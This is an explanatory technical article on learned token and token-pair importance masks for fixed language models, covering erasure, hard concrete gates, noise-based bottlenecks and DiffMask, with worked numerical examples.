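# Learned importance masks for tokens and token pairs in fixed language models

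## What does a learned importance mask measure?

A language model is a program trained on text to make predictions from a piece of writing, such as the next word or a label for the whole passage. Each prediction depends on millions or billions of numbers, the model's weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about why a text got its label by reading them. One tool for finding out is a learned importance mask, a set of adjustable gates with one gate for each word or pair of words that the model can receive. Gradient descent, the gradual error reduction that also trains language models, closes as many gates as it can while preserving the prediction. The model's weights do not change.

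Researchers use such masks to explain predictions by showing which words a model needed to arrive at a label. They also use them to select tests. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a model's internal activity a set of test sentences triggered, counting only important words and word pairs, and dropped the sentences that added nothing to the total.

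Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that outputs the probability that a review is positive, gives 0.95 for the review "The film was funny and moving." The words the classifier needed may differ from the ones a human reader would point to, "funny" and "moving". The classifier may depend on both adjectives, on only one, or on something no reader would think of, such as a tendency of favourable reviewers to write "film" where others write "movie".

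### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Software first splits the classifier's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common adjective is usually one token, but a rare one may be several. The model then represents each token as an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. In the smaller version of BERT, a language model from Google, the vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, apart from differences due to position, "moving" has the same embedding in a film review as in an advertisement for a removal firm.

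Attention is the step that brings context in. BERT and most later language models are Transformers, networks in which every layer rewrites each token's vector with information drawn from the other tokens. For a receiving token i and a source token j, the layer computes a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kⱼ, and from these an attention weight:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

d is the size of the vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 over all source tokens. The layer then adds up the source tokens' value vectors (a third transformation of the same vectors) in proportion to these weights, and passes the sum through a small network. BERT's smaller version has 12 layers, each with 12 separate sets of attention weights. By the upper layers, the vector at "film" may contain much information about "funny".

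De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, object to the common practice of using attention weights to measure importance, because a low weight does not guarantee that the network ignores the token. In the computation above, the final layer may put little weight on "funny" and still get its content through "film".

### Erasure

A more direct test, called erasure, is to remove a token and run the model again. If the prediction doesn't change, the token is considered unimportant. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, tried this on classifiers for sentences from film reviews. They erased one word at a time, recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and averaged this change over all test sentences containing the word.

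In the most accurate classifier tested, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, "greatest" scored 9.5. The same word scored 5.6 in a one-directional version and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network. The test sentences were the same for all three, so the scores measure how much each classifier relies on the word, and only indirectly measure the word itself. Some scores were negative, which means the classifier did better without the word. For example, one positive review contained the phrase "skip work to see it", and erasing "skip" brought the classifier closer to the right label.

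Erasing words one at a time can miss words that matter. If "funny" is erased but "moving" stays, the probability may not drop at all. Detecting this requires trying sets of words, and the number of sets doubles with every added word, so a sentence of 25 words has more than 33 million subsets. De Cao and colleagues ran an exact search on a small sentiment classifier, but only for sentences of up to 25 words, which left out almost half of their sentences. Li and colleagues avoided the search by keeping the sentiment model fixed and training a second model to pick the smallest set of words whose removal flips the label. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that was larger when it removed fewer words.

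### Gates in front of a fixed model

A mask makes it possible to learn which tokens to erase by gradient descent. Each token i has a gate zᵢ that multiplies its embedding xᵢ. A gate of 1 leaves the embedding unchanged, and a gate of 0 sets it to zero. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021) use this plain version in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*. They feed the masked embeddings x′ to the same model f and compare the new output f(x′) with the original output f(x). Training balances keeping the two outputs close against removing as many irrelevant words as possible. Each gate opens or closes at random with some probability during training, and its probability of being open after training is the token's importance score.

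Multiplying by zero takes it for granted that a vector of zeros carries no information, and nothing in the model's training guarantees that. De Cao and colleagues therefore put a learned vector b in the place of a masked token:

x′ᵢ = zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b

The choice of this replacement value can make a measurable difference. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), whose method in *What made you do this?* also blanks out parts of the input, found that zeros disturbed the predictions more than average values did.

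The weights of the model f stay fixed while the mask is fitted. Training adjusts the gates and, depending on the method, the replacement vector or a small network that predicts the gates. De Cao and colleagues train such a network to take the model's internal vectors as input and output a gate for each token. Sekhon and colleagues insert a mask layer between the embeddings and the rest of the model and train only that layer. They then check the masked model against the original model's predictions, not the true labels. The score of Li and colleagues, by contrast, depends on the correct label. A mask fitted to reproduce the model's own output can explain a wrong prediction just as well as a right one.

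*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) also uses word masks, but to improve a classifier. A mask learned together with its classifier describes the changed classifier and is not evidence about the earlier one.

### Sufficient and necessary tokens

The training aim just described favors sufficient tokens, which preserve the prediction when everything else is removed. "Important" can also mean necessary, describing tokens that the prediction cannot do without. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "I hate women" and a perfect detector of hate speech. The token "women" is necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it is far from sufficient, because mentioning women is not hateful.

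Their method estimates both quantities by having a generative language model rewrite parts of the sentence. Necessity is roughly how often the label changes when the model replaces the token, and sufficiency is how often the label stays the same when the token is kept and other words change. In real detectors, the two numbers corresponded to different faults. When a group's name was too close to sufficient, the detector tended to flag harmless sentences about that group. When the name was barely necessary, the detector tended to ignore the target of the abuse, so it could label a sentence about hating cauliflower as hate speech.

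*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions. Write f(S) for the model's average output when only the tokens in the set S keep their values and random draws replace the rest, f(all) for the output on the full text, and f(∅) for the average output when no token keeps its value. For a small tolerance ε:

- S is sufficient if f(S) is within ε of f(all).
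- S is necessary if f(all tokens except S) is within ε of f(∅).

S is necessary in this sense only if removing it lowers the output all the way to what it would be with no information.

Now suppose that the classifier treats the two adjectives in the film review as equally positive, that either one alone has the same effect on its output as both, and that the other words have no effect.

| Tokens erased | Probability of "positive" |
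|---|---|
| none | 0.95 |
| "funny" | 0.95 |
| "moving" | 0.95 |
| "funny" and "moving" | 0.50 |

Each adjective is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary, but the pair is both sufficient and necessary. Erasing one word at a time would give each adjective a score of zero, although the two together account for the whole prediction.

What does a mask do with this review? Let p and q be the probabilities that the gates of "funny" and "moving" are open. Let training charge a cost λ for each open gate and a larger cost c whenever both are closed, since the prediction is then lost. If the gates open independently, the expected cost is

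c(1 − p)(1 − q) + λ(p + q)

and its lowest value is λ, at p = 1 and q = 0 or the other way round. Keeping both open costs 2λ. A mask fitted to this one review therefore ends up with a score of 1 for one adjective and 0 for the other, and an accident such as the starting values of the gates settles which. A closed gate on "moving" means that the classifier could do without "moving" as long as "funny" was there. Concluding that the classifier ignored "moving" is an error, which De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias.

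Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, study such cases in toy models whose rules are fully known. One model rates the taste of a beer, and on the review "Tastes good, refreshing." the word "Tastes" with either adjective is enough to yield the score of 0.6. The review therefore has two smallest sufficient sets, but many methods return only one. Shapley values, a game-theoretic score that averages a token's contribution over all combinations of the other tokens, are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective. The equal scores are fair, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the model needs both adjectives or only one.

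Another of their models scores a film 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for plain "good". When a review contains both "nice" and "very good", the output is 0.9 and the smallest sufficient set is "very" and "good". But the Shapley value of "nice" is 0.367, about three times the 0.116 for "very", because the model relies on "nice" when "good" is absent. Camburu and colleagues accept both the set and the Shapley values as true explanations of the prediction. I find it hard to disagree, since the model's rules are known and support both.

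Trained networks also show this kind of redundancy. To find a sufficient set, Carter and colleagues repeatedly masked the token whose loss hurt the prediction least, until they had a small set that was still enough for the network to make the same decision. They then masked that set and searched the remaining text for another. In one long beer review, they found three separate sets of words, each enough for the network to predict a positive aroma rating. This procedure finds several small sets for a model that works like a logical OR and a single large set for one that works like an AND.

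*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proposes optimising a mask for both properties together by minimising a weighted sum of two gaps: the distance between f(S) and f(all), and the distance between f(all tokens except S) and f(∅). If the second gap has any weight, keeping "funny" alone no longer gives a perfect score, because "moving" still holds the output at 0.95 after "funny" is removed. If the mask can keep two tokens, the best choice is "funny" and "moving".

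In current systems too, importance scores can do well on a test of necessity but less well on a test of sufficiency. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) tested Shapley-type scores on 728 utterances. Deleting the highest-scoring positions lowered the probability of the predicted class much faster than random deletion (0.137 against 0.024, measured as area under the curve). Keeping only those positions raised that probability on average, but moved the predicted strength of the sentiment further from its original value than keeping randomly chosen positions did (0.180 against 0.166). These scores did not come from learned masks, but a mask trained for sufficiency may likewise fail a test of necessity.

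### Faithfulness and plausibility

A mask that keeps only "funny" and "moving" will look correct to most people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. If the classifier really depended on the word "film", a mask that kept only "film" would be more faithful, even though it would look absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the worst case to be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one that persuades a judge to trust a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

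Asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help users make better decisions does not establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. De Cao and colleagues compare their masks with human sentiment labels and find that their BERT classifier relied more on strongly positive and negative words, as people do. They treat this as a sign of plausibility, not faithfulness.

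Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation loses information by simplifying and so will be wrong on some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring this degree as an open problem, because the model's decision process is not directly observable and the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

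## How is a mask over tokens learned while the model stays fixed?

Researchers required a mask to have few open gates and keep the output almost the same before they used masks on fixed models. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) looks for a short selection of words, a "rationale", that suffices for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. It trains the network that selects the words together with the network that predicts from them. De Cao and colleagues apply the same two requirements to an already trained model.

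### The objective

For a text of n tokens, the quantity to minimise is the number of open gates:

L₀(z) = number of tokens i with zᵢ ≠ 0

Let y = f(x) be the model's output on the full text and ŷ = f(x′) its output on the masked text. The mask must also satisfy

D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

The divergence D is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they differ more. The margin m is the largest divergence that still counts as "almost the same". De Cao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums y · log(y/ŷ) over all possible outputs. They set the margin to 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering.

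These margins can allow large changes in the prediction. If masking lowers the film review's probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.80, the divergence is 0.09. If it lowers the probability to 0.50, the divergence is 0.495, so a mask with a margin of 0.5 could close every gate in that review and still pass. With five labels, going from 0.95 for one label to 0.20 for each would give a divergence of about 1.34, well outside the margin. The same m can therefore limit masking for one classifier but have no effect for another.

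Minimising one quantity under a limit on another is hard to do directly, so De Cao and colleagues merge the two into a single expression, called a Lagrangian:

max over λ ≥ 0, min over the mask: L₀(z) + λ · (D(y ‖ ŷ) − m)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for changing the output. (In the earlier example with two adjectives, λ was the penalty for an open gate.) Training adjusts the mask to lower the expression and adjusts λ to raise it. While the divergence is above the margin, the bracket is positive and λ grows, until preserving the output outweighs closing gates. Once the divergence is below the margin, λ shrinks and the count of open gates again has more influence on the mask. Other methods fix the relative weight of the two terms in advance, which is simpler, but the user then has to guess which weight will give a tolerable change in the output.

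Training doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs them to compute how the divergence depends on each gate. If x′ᵢ is the masked embedding, with the replacement vector b behind a closed gate, then

∂D/∂zᵢ = (xᵢ − b) · ∂D/∂x′ᵢ

The last factor comes from the usual backward pass through the fixed model. If moving the embedding from b towards xᵢ brings the output closer to the original, the derivative is negative and gradient descent opens the gate further.

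### A count has no slope

Gradient descent cannot minimize the count L₀ directly. Moving a gate from 0.7 to 0.6 does not change the count, so the derivative is zero. The count changes only when a gate reaches zero, where it jumps and has no derivative.

Penalising the sum of the gate values, instead of the number of nonzero gates, gives the penalty a slope everywhere. But a gate of 0.3 then adds only 30% as much penalty as a gate of 1, so training can reduce the penalty by letting many tokens through faintly. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) describes the corresponding effect when removing a network's weights. Penalising the size of the weights shrinks all of them, including the useful ones, whereas penalising the number of nonzero weights adds the same amount for each one, whatever its size.

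The usual solution is to make the gates random. Gate i is open with probability pᵢ, and training adjusts the probabilities to minimise the average of the Lagrangian over random masks. The average number of open gates is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, which is smooth. The average divergence depends on all 2ⁿ possible masks, so the three methods below estimate its gradient from a few random draws.

### REINFORCE

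The oldest of the three, known as REINFORCE or the score-function estimate, treats the model as a black box. Let C(z) be the total cost of a mask, and let θᵢ be the log-odds of gate i, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). For independent gates,

∂E[C]/∂θᵢ = E[C(z) · (zᵢ − pᵢ)]

where E is the average over random masks. In practice, one draws a mask, runs the model on the masked text, computes the cost, and multiplies it by zᵢ − pᵢ for each gate. Gates that were open in an expensive mask become less likely to open, and gates that were closed in it become more likely to. The model's own gradients are never needed, so the method also works when only the outputs are available.

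Its weakness is noise. Suppose each gate for the six words of "The film was funny and moving" is open half the time, and the loss is 1 for each open gate plus 10 if both adjectives are closed. "The" has no effect on the output, so its true gradient comes only from the count of open gates and is 0.25, a mild push towards closing. If the draw leaves only "The" open, the loss is 11 and the estimate for "The" is 5.5. If the draw opens only "film", "funny" and "moving", the loss is 3 and the estimate is −1.5, a push in the wrong direction. Both estimates mostly reflect which other gates were open.

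Subtracting a running average of recent losses reduces the variance of the estimates without changing their average. Here the average loss is 5.5, and the two estimates become 2.75 and 1.25, which now have the right sign but are still five to eleven times too large. The errors cancel over many draws, but each draw requires a run of the model. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) attributes the high variance to the large number of possible selections, which random draws explore poorly. Louizos and colleagues add that stronger corrections need either extra models or several runs of the network per step.

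### The Gumbel-softmax

A different approach moves the randomness out of the gates, so that the gradient can pass through them. It starts from a way of making random choices that *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out in two steps. To choose among options with probabilities πⱼ:

1. For each option, draw a number uⱼ evenly between 0 and 1 and compute gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ).
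2. Choose the option with the largest log πⱼ + gⱼ.

This gives each option exactly its probability πⱼ. Once the uⱼ are drawn, the choice depends only on the πⱼ. But because the largest value is picked, the choice still jumps between options as the πⱼ vary. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) instead divides the values by a temperature τ and applies a softmax.

A gate has only two options, open and closed, and the formula reduces to

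zᵢ = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + aᵢ) / τ)

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and aᵢ is the gate's location parameter, its log-odds of being open. For a = 0 and u = 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives a gate of 0.60 and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.98. As τ approaches zero, the gates become the yes-or-no choices of the original problem. As it grows, they all drift towards one half.

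Each gate now gets a gradient that depends on its own token, through the factor (xᵢ − b) above, but training solves a slightly different problem. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduces the same kind of smoothed choice under another name, reports that the gradients are biased for the original yes-or-no objective but unbiased and low in variance for the smoothed one. It also reports that gradually lowering the temperature during training made no important difference in its experiments.

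A more serious drawback for masks is that these gates never reach zero. A gate of 0.02 still lets through 2 percent of the embedding, which the model may be able to use. De Cao and colleagues stress that only an exact zero is certain to hide a token. A mask of nearly closed gates could therefore preserve the output because the model can still use the tokens that were supposedly removed.

### Hard concrete gates

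Louizos and colleagues solved this problem while looking for a way to prune networks, that is, to remove weights during training. Their hard concrete gate takes the smoothed gate above, stretches it a little past 0 and 1, and cuts off what sticks out. A gate with location a produces a value as follows:

1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / τ).
3. Stretch s from the range (0, 1) to the range (γ, ζ), where γ is below 0 and ζ is above 1: s̄ = s · (ζ − γ) + γ.
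4. Set z to s̄, but to 0 if s̄ is negative and to 1 if s̄ is above 1.

In their experiments τ is 2/3, γ is −0.1 and ζ is 1.1, so the third step is s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1. Three draws show what this does at two locations:

| u | s̄ at a = 0 | gate at a = 0 | s̄ at a = −3 | gate at a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

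The gate is closed whenever s is below 1/12. The probability that this does not happen has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(a − τ · log(−γ/ζ))

With the settings above, −γ/ζ is 1/11, its logarithm is −2.40, and the formula becomes sigmoid(a + 1.60). A location of 0 gives a probability of 0.83 of staying open, and a location of −3 gives 0.20. Adding these probabilities over all tokens gives the average L₀ exactly, so only the divergence needs random draws. The sum also has a nonzero slope everywhere.

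Stretching also leaves some draws without a gradient. When a draw falls outside the range and the last step cuts it off, a small change in the location doesn't change the gate's value, so the divergence gives that gate no gradient. About two thirds of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1 at a = 0, but only 19 percent do at a = −3, so a gate that has mostly closed rarely gets a gradient that would reopen it if the model needs its token. The starting location therefore matters. De Cao and colleagues start their gates at a location of about 5, where they are almost always open, and call this fundamental for good convergence.

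The same probability serves them as the token's importance score, so the score depends on the settings as well as the location. De Cao and colleagues use a temperature of 0.2 and a stretch from −0.2 to 1.0, which lets a gate be exactly 0 but never exactly 1, since for their purpose only the difference between zero and not zero matters. Under those settings a location of 0 gives 0.58 instead of 0.83, and −3 gives 0.06 instead of 0.20. Comparing raw scores from two methods is therefore meaningless unless the settings match. (Anyone implementing the gate from the appendix of De Cao and colleagues should also know that it prints the two ends of the stretch in reverse, which would close the gates with the highest locations.)

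A gate's score also differs from its value after training. To get a fixed gate, Louizos and colleagues drop the random part and use 1.2 · sigmoid(a) − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. This gives 0.5 at a = 0 and exactly 0 at a = −3, even though the score at a = −3 is 0.20.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, brought gates of this type to text, training a classifier together with its word selector. Because the average number of selected words is easy to compute, they could steer training towards a chosen share. De Cao and colleagues, who work with a fixed model, instead minimise the count and limit the change in the output.

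Hard concrete gates remain common in work on language models, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Matryoshka Attribution* that they need heavy manual tuning, are unstable to train, and require a newly trained mask for every new level of sparsity. Their alternative fixes the number of open gates at each training step, so it needs no penalty on that number.

### Comparison with exact search

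De Cao and colleagues checked how close a learned mask comes to the smallest possible set of tokens, using the small recurrent sentiment classifier on which they had run the exact search, with sentences of up to 25 words. They fitted hard concrete gates to each sentence separately and did the same with REINFORCE, using a running average of the loss to reduce its noise.

| | REINFORCE | Hard concrete gates |
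|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal mask | 9% | 33% |
| Precision on tokens | 75% | 81% |
| Recall on tokens | 81% | 86% |
| F1 on tokens | 74% | 81% |

Precision is the share of the mask's tokens that the exact search also kept, recall is the share of the search's tokens that the mask also kept, and F1 combines the two. Both methods kept similar proportions of the tokens, so the hard concrete gates did better by choosing more of the tokens that the search kept.

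Even so, they missed the optimum in two sentences out of three. Some of the token errors may be harmless, because if a mask keeps "moving" where the search kept "funny", precision and recall both fall even though either word alone would be enough. The test also covers only one small model and short sentences. For a large model, nobody can run the search that would show how far a mask is from the best one.

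The test also doesn't show whether the best mask is a good explanation. The hindsight bias described earlier is strongest in the exact search, which discards every token it can. De Cao and colleagues use the search to test the optimiser, and they avoid the bias by predicting the gates from the model's internal layers.

### Adding noise

A mask can also hide a token by drowning it in noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, add random noise to every word's embedding and learn how much each word can take. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise on word i, and Φ(x) is the vector that some chosen layer computes from the sentence, the quantity to minimise is, up to constants,

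−Σᵢ log σᵢ + w · E‖Φ(x + noise) − Φ(x)‖²

The first term rewards more noise, and the second, with weight w, penalises any disturbance of the layer. If a word ends up with a large σᵢ, the layer has discarded that word's details. Each doubling of σᵢ means one more discarded bit for each number in the embedding. There is no step function, so ordinary gradient descent is enough.

Guan and colleagues tried this on a network that learns to reverse sequences of the letters a, b, c and d. The learned noise showed that, at each step, the last layer mainly held the information the task needs, namely the letters just written and the nearby input letters, including the one to write next. Guan and colleagues distinguish this measure from importance for the output. It reflects how precisely a layer encodes a word, and a layer can encode a word precisely even if the word has little effect on the output.

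Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, connect noise to the prediction itself, for networks that classify images. They replace part of the signal r inside the network with noise ε:

t = z · r + (1 − z) · ε

The gate z can take any value between 0 and 1, and the noise has the same mean and variance as the signal usually has. The theory behind the method is the information bottleneck, which looks for an intermediate quantity T that keeps as much information as possible about the output Y and as little as possible about the input X:

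maximise I(Y; T) − β · I(X; T)

I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about another, measured in bits. The weight β sets how much accuracy to give up for a bit saved. In training, the ordinary classification loss stands in for the first term. For the second, Schulz and colleagues compare the distribution of t for this input with pure noise, which gives an upper limit on the information that gets through. If r lies k standard deviations from its mean, the cost of one gate works out as

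−log(1 − z) + ½ · ((1 − z)² + z²k² − 1)

The penalty is zero for a closed gate (z = 0). For k = 1, it is 0.64 bits for a half-open gate (z = 0.5) and 3.2 bits at z = 0.9. For k = 3, the penalty for a half-open gate rises to 2.1 bits, because a more unusual value carries more information. The penalty grows without limit as z approaches 1, so no gate opens completely.

Scores in bits mean the same thing for different inputs and models, unlike the probabilities of hard concrete gates. Because each score is an upper limit on the information that passes through a region, a score of zero also guarantees that the network did not need that region for its prediction. Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use the region when there is no noise. The guarantee therefore covers only what the network can do without, and hindsight bias fully applies to it. They also warn that when an image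 contains the same evidence twice, the method may discard one copy, just as a mask discards one of the two adjectives in the film review.

The methods also differ in what the mask has to preserve. De Cao and colleagues penalise any large change in the output. Schulz and colleagues use a classification loss that penalises only a low probability for the target class. After fitting, that probability is usually close to 1, which they take as a sign that the mask has removed only evidence against the class. In a mixed film review classified as positive, such a mask would tend to remove the complaints and explain a more confident verdict than the classifier gave.

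Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to BERT. They inserted the noise after the ninth of its 12 layers, added up the bits for each token, and then removed the top 11 percent of tokens from the input of the original, noise-free model. On film reviews, this lowered the probability of the target label by 0.229 on average. Removing tokens chosen by integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, lowered it by 0.090, and removing random tokens lowered it by 0.011. On news articles, the bottleneck did slightly worse than integrated gradients, with a drop of 0.029 compared with 0.036.

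The choice of layer made a large difference, and adding noise after layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores. After the first layer, each vector still mostly represents its own token. By the ninth, attention has mixed information across tokens many times, so a high score means that the vector at that position matters, but its information may have come from another word. The removal test suggests that, on film reviews, a position's score is still a good enough guide to the importance of the word there.

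### What replaces a masked token

All these methods must replace a hidden token with something, so a mask can only show that a token is dispensable relative to that replacement.

Zeros are the simplest replacement for a masked token and need no training, but they may act as meaningful input to the model. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing token or the unusual input of zeros.

Another possible replacement is BERT's mask symbol, which stood for hidden words during pretraining. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) uses the embedding of this symbol, with Gumbel-softmax gates, in a classifier trained together with its mask. The symbol appeared often in BERT's training, so it is a less unusual input than zeros. But BERT was trained to predict the word behind it, so a closed gate may mean that the word was easy to predict from its neighbours rather than that it had no influence. De Cao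 and colleagues suspect the same problem in their question-answering results, even though they use a learned vector. Their masks drop prepositions and conjunctions early, and they suggest that BERT can fill these in.

Noise with the right mean and variance keeps the numbers inside the network at their usual size when a gate is fully closed, but when a gate is half open, signal and noise partly cancel and the variance drops to about half. Noise also makes the model's output vary from run to run. To steady the training, Schulz and colleagues feed in ten copies of each image with different noise, but their scores still vary slightly from one fit to the next.

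A learned replacement vector can adapt to the model, so no one has to guess which vector is neutral, but it can also adapt too closely to a single input. De Cao and colleagues fitted a mask and a replacement vector to one sentence at a time, hiding internal vectors of their BERT classifier instead of input tokens. The mask closed every gate in every layer, because the replacement vector had become specific to the sentence and could stand in for everything removed. When they still fitted one sentence at a time but did not learn the vector, no clear pattern emerged. The masks were informative only when they learned the gates and the replacement vector over many sentences together, so that the vector could not encode the answer for any one of them.

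## Should a mask be fitted to one input or learned across many?

A mask fitted to a single text can rely on anything that happens to preserve the model's prediction for that text. De Cao and colleagues show this problem with a task simple enough to check by hand. A small network receives a sequence of up to ten digits and a query of two digits, such as 8 and 1, and outputs whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s.

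The sequence 8 3 8 1 5 8 1 has three 8s and two 1s, so the correct answer to whether it has more 8s than 1s is yes. A mask fitted to this sequence needs to keep only one 8, because one 8 still outnumbers no 1s. But the network answers more than 99% of test sequences correctly, which it could not do without counting both digits. Concluding from the mask that it ignored the other digits would be hindsight bias.

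In the review with two adjectives, requiring necessity as well as sufficiency forced both words into the mask, but that doesn't work here. Removing one 8 leaves two 8s and two 1s, so the answer changes to no, which is also the answer when every digit is masked (assuming a masked digit counts as neither 8 nor 1). The single 8 is therefore both sufficient and necessary, even though five digits went into the count.

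### DiffMask

The method that De Cao and colleagues propose, DiffMask, predicts the gates from the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. The predictor is a set of small classifiers, trained over a whole dataset. Researchers call the result an amortised mask, because one round of training serves all later inputs. To get a mask for layer ℓ, DiffMask works as follows:

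1. Run the fixed model on the full text and store the hidden states.
2. At every layer k from 0 (the embeddings) up to ℓ, give a small classifier the token's embedding and its hidden state at that layer. The classifier outputs a "vote" vᵢ(k), drawn from a hard concrete gate, and a vote of zero means "drop token i".
3. Multiply the votes: zᵢ = vᵢ(0) · vᵢ(1) · … · vᵢ(ℓ). A single zero is enough to drop the token.
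4. Put the learned replacement vector in the place of every dropped token, run the model again from the bottom, and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust the classifiers and the replacement vector to drop as many tokens as possible across the dataset while keeping the outputs close.

A token's importance score at layer ℓ is the probability that the product of its votes up to that layer is not zero. If the votes at three successive layers are nonzero with probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, the score is 0.98 after the first, 0.93 after the second and 0.37 after the third. Scores never rise with depth, so we can look for the layer at which a token becomes dispensable.

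The classifiers avoid the bias because their inputs contain so little information. At the embedding layer, the input for an 8 is the same in every sequence, whatever the query, so the classifier cannot safely drop even the 3 and the 5. The network's next layer combines each digit with the query. From then on, the hidden state indicates whether a digit is one of the two to be counted, and DiffMask drops the others. But it still cannot single out one 8 and discard the rest, so it keeps all the 8s and 1s.

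The costs from the film review show the same effect in numbers. There, training charged λ for each open gate and c for losing the prediction. Suppose the gate for "moving" depends only on the word itself, and that in a share r of the reviews containing it, some other open adjective already secures the prediction. Closing the gate saves λ every time but loses the prediction in the remaining reviews, so the gate stays open as long as

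c(1 − r) > λ

With c = 10 and λ = 1, "moving" stays in the mask unless r, the share of its reviews in which another adjective makes it redundant, exceeds 90%. Fitting a mask to only the one review that also contains "funny" sets r to 1.

In higher layers, attention may have carried information about "funny" into the vector at "moving", and the gate may then close for this review alone. The safer interpretation is that a separate classifier can predict from the hidden state that the token can be dropped. De Cao and colleagues interpret this as the model "knowing" it at that layer, but the model's later layers may not use that information, and they may still use "moving" when it is there.

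### Evidence for DiffMask

For the digit task, De Cao and colleagues designed the network so that they would know the correct attribution. The first layer combines each digit with the query, and a recurrent layer then reads through the results and counts. They limited each of the first layer's hidden states to two numbers and plotted them. A straight line separated the digits in the query from all others, so the first layer acts as a filter. The correct attribution therefore gives equal shares to the hidden states of all the 8s and 1s and nothing to the rest.

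They measured each method's distance from this answer by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical attributions and at most 0.69:

| Method | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Exact erasure | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Noise (Guan and colleagues) | 0.24 |
| Information bottleneck (Schulz and colleagues) | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

For comparison, giving all the credit to one 8 in the sequence above would produce a divergence of 0.42. But the test favours DiffMask, because the network separates relevant from irrelevant digits in a single layer, in a form that a small classifier can easily read. Few language models are likely to separate relevant from irrelevant inputs so cleanly.

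Nobody knows the correct attribution on real tasks, so the checks are weaker. De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a 12-layer BERT that classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Masking 46.3% of the input tokens moved the classifier's F1 score on the validation set from 37.9 to 38.3. Masking 67.6% of the hidden states instead gave a score of 38.9. The masks therefore do not make the classifier worse at its task. But F1 compares predictions with the true labels, so it can stay level while individual predictions change, if the gains and losses cancel out.

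They also trained DiffMask with five random seeds. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores therefore depend little on the seed, unlike those of a fitted mask, where chance can decide between "funny" and "moving". All five runs could still share an error.

Comparing the masks for inputs with those for hidden states gives some insight into how the classifier works. BERT adds a marker at the start and end of each sentence. DiffMask drops both markers as inputs but ranks their hidden states as the most important. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can infer the markers without being given them and uses their positions to collect information from the rest of the sentence. The final classification depends on the start marker's last hidden state. DiffMask gave that state the highest score in 99% of validation sentences,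 compared with 71% for the information bottleneck.

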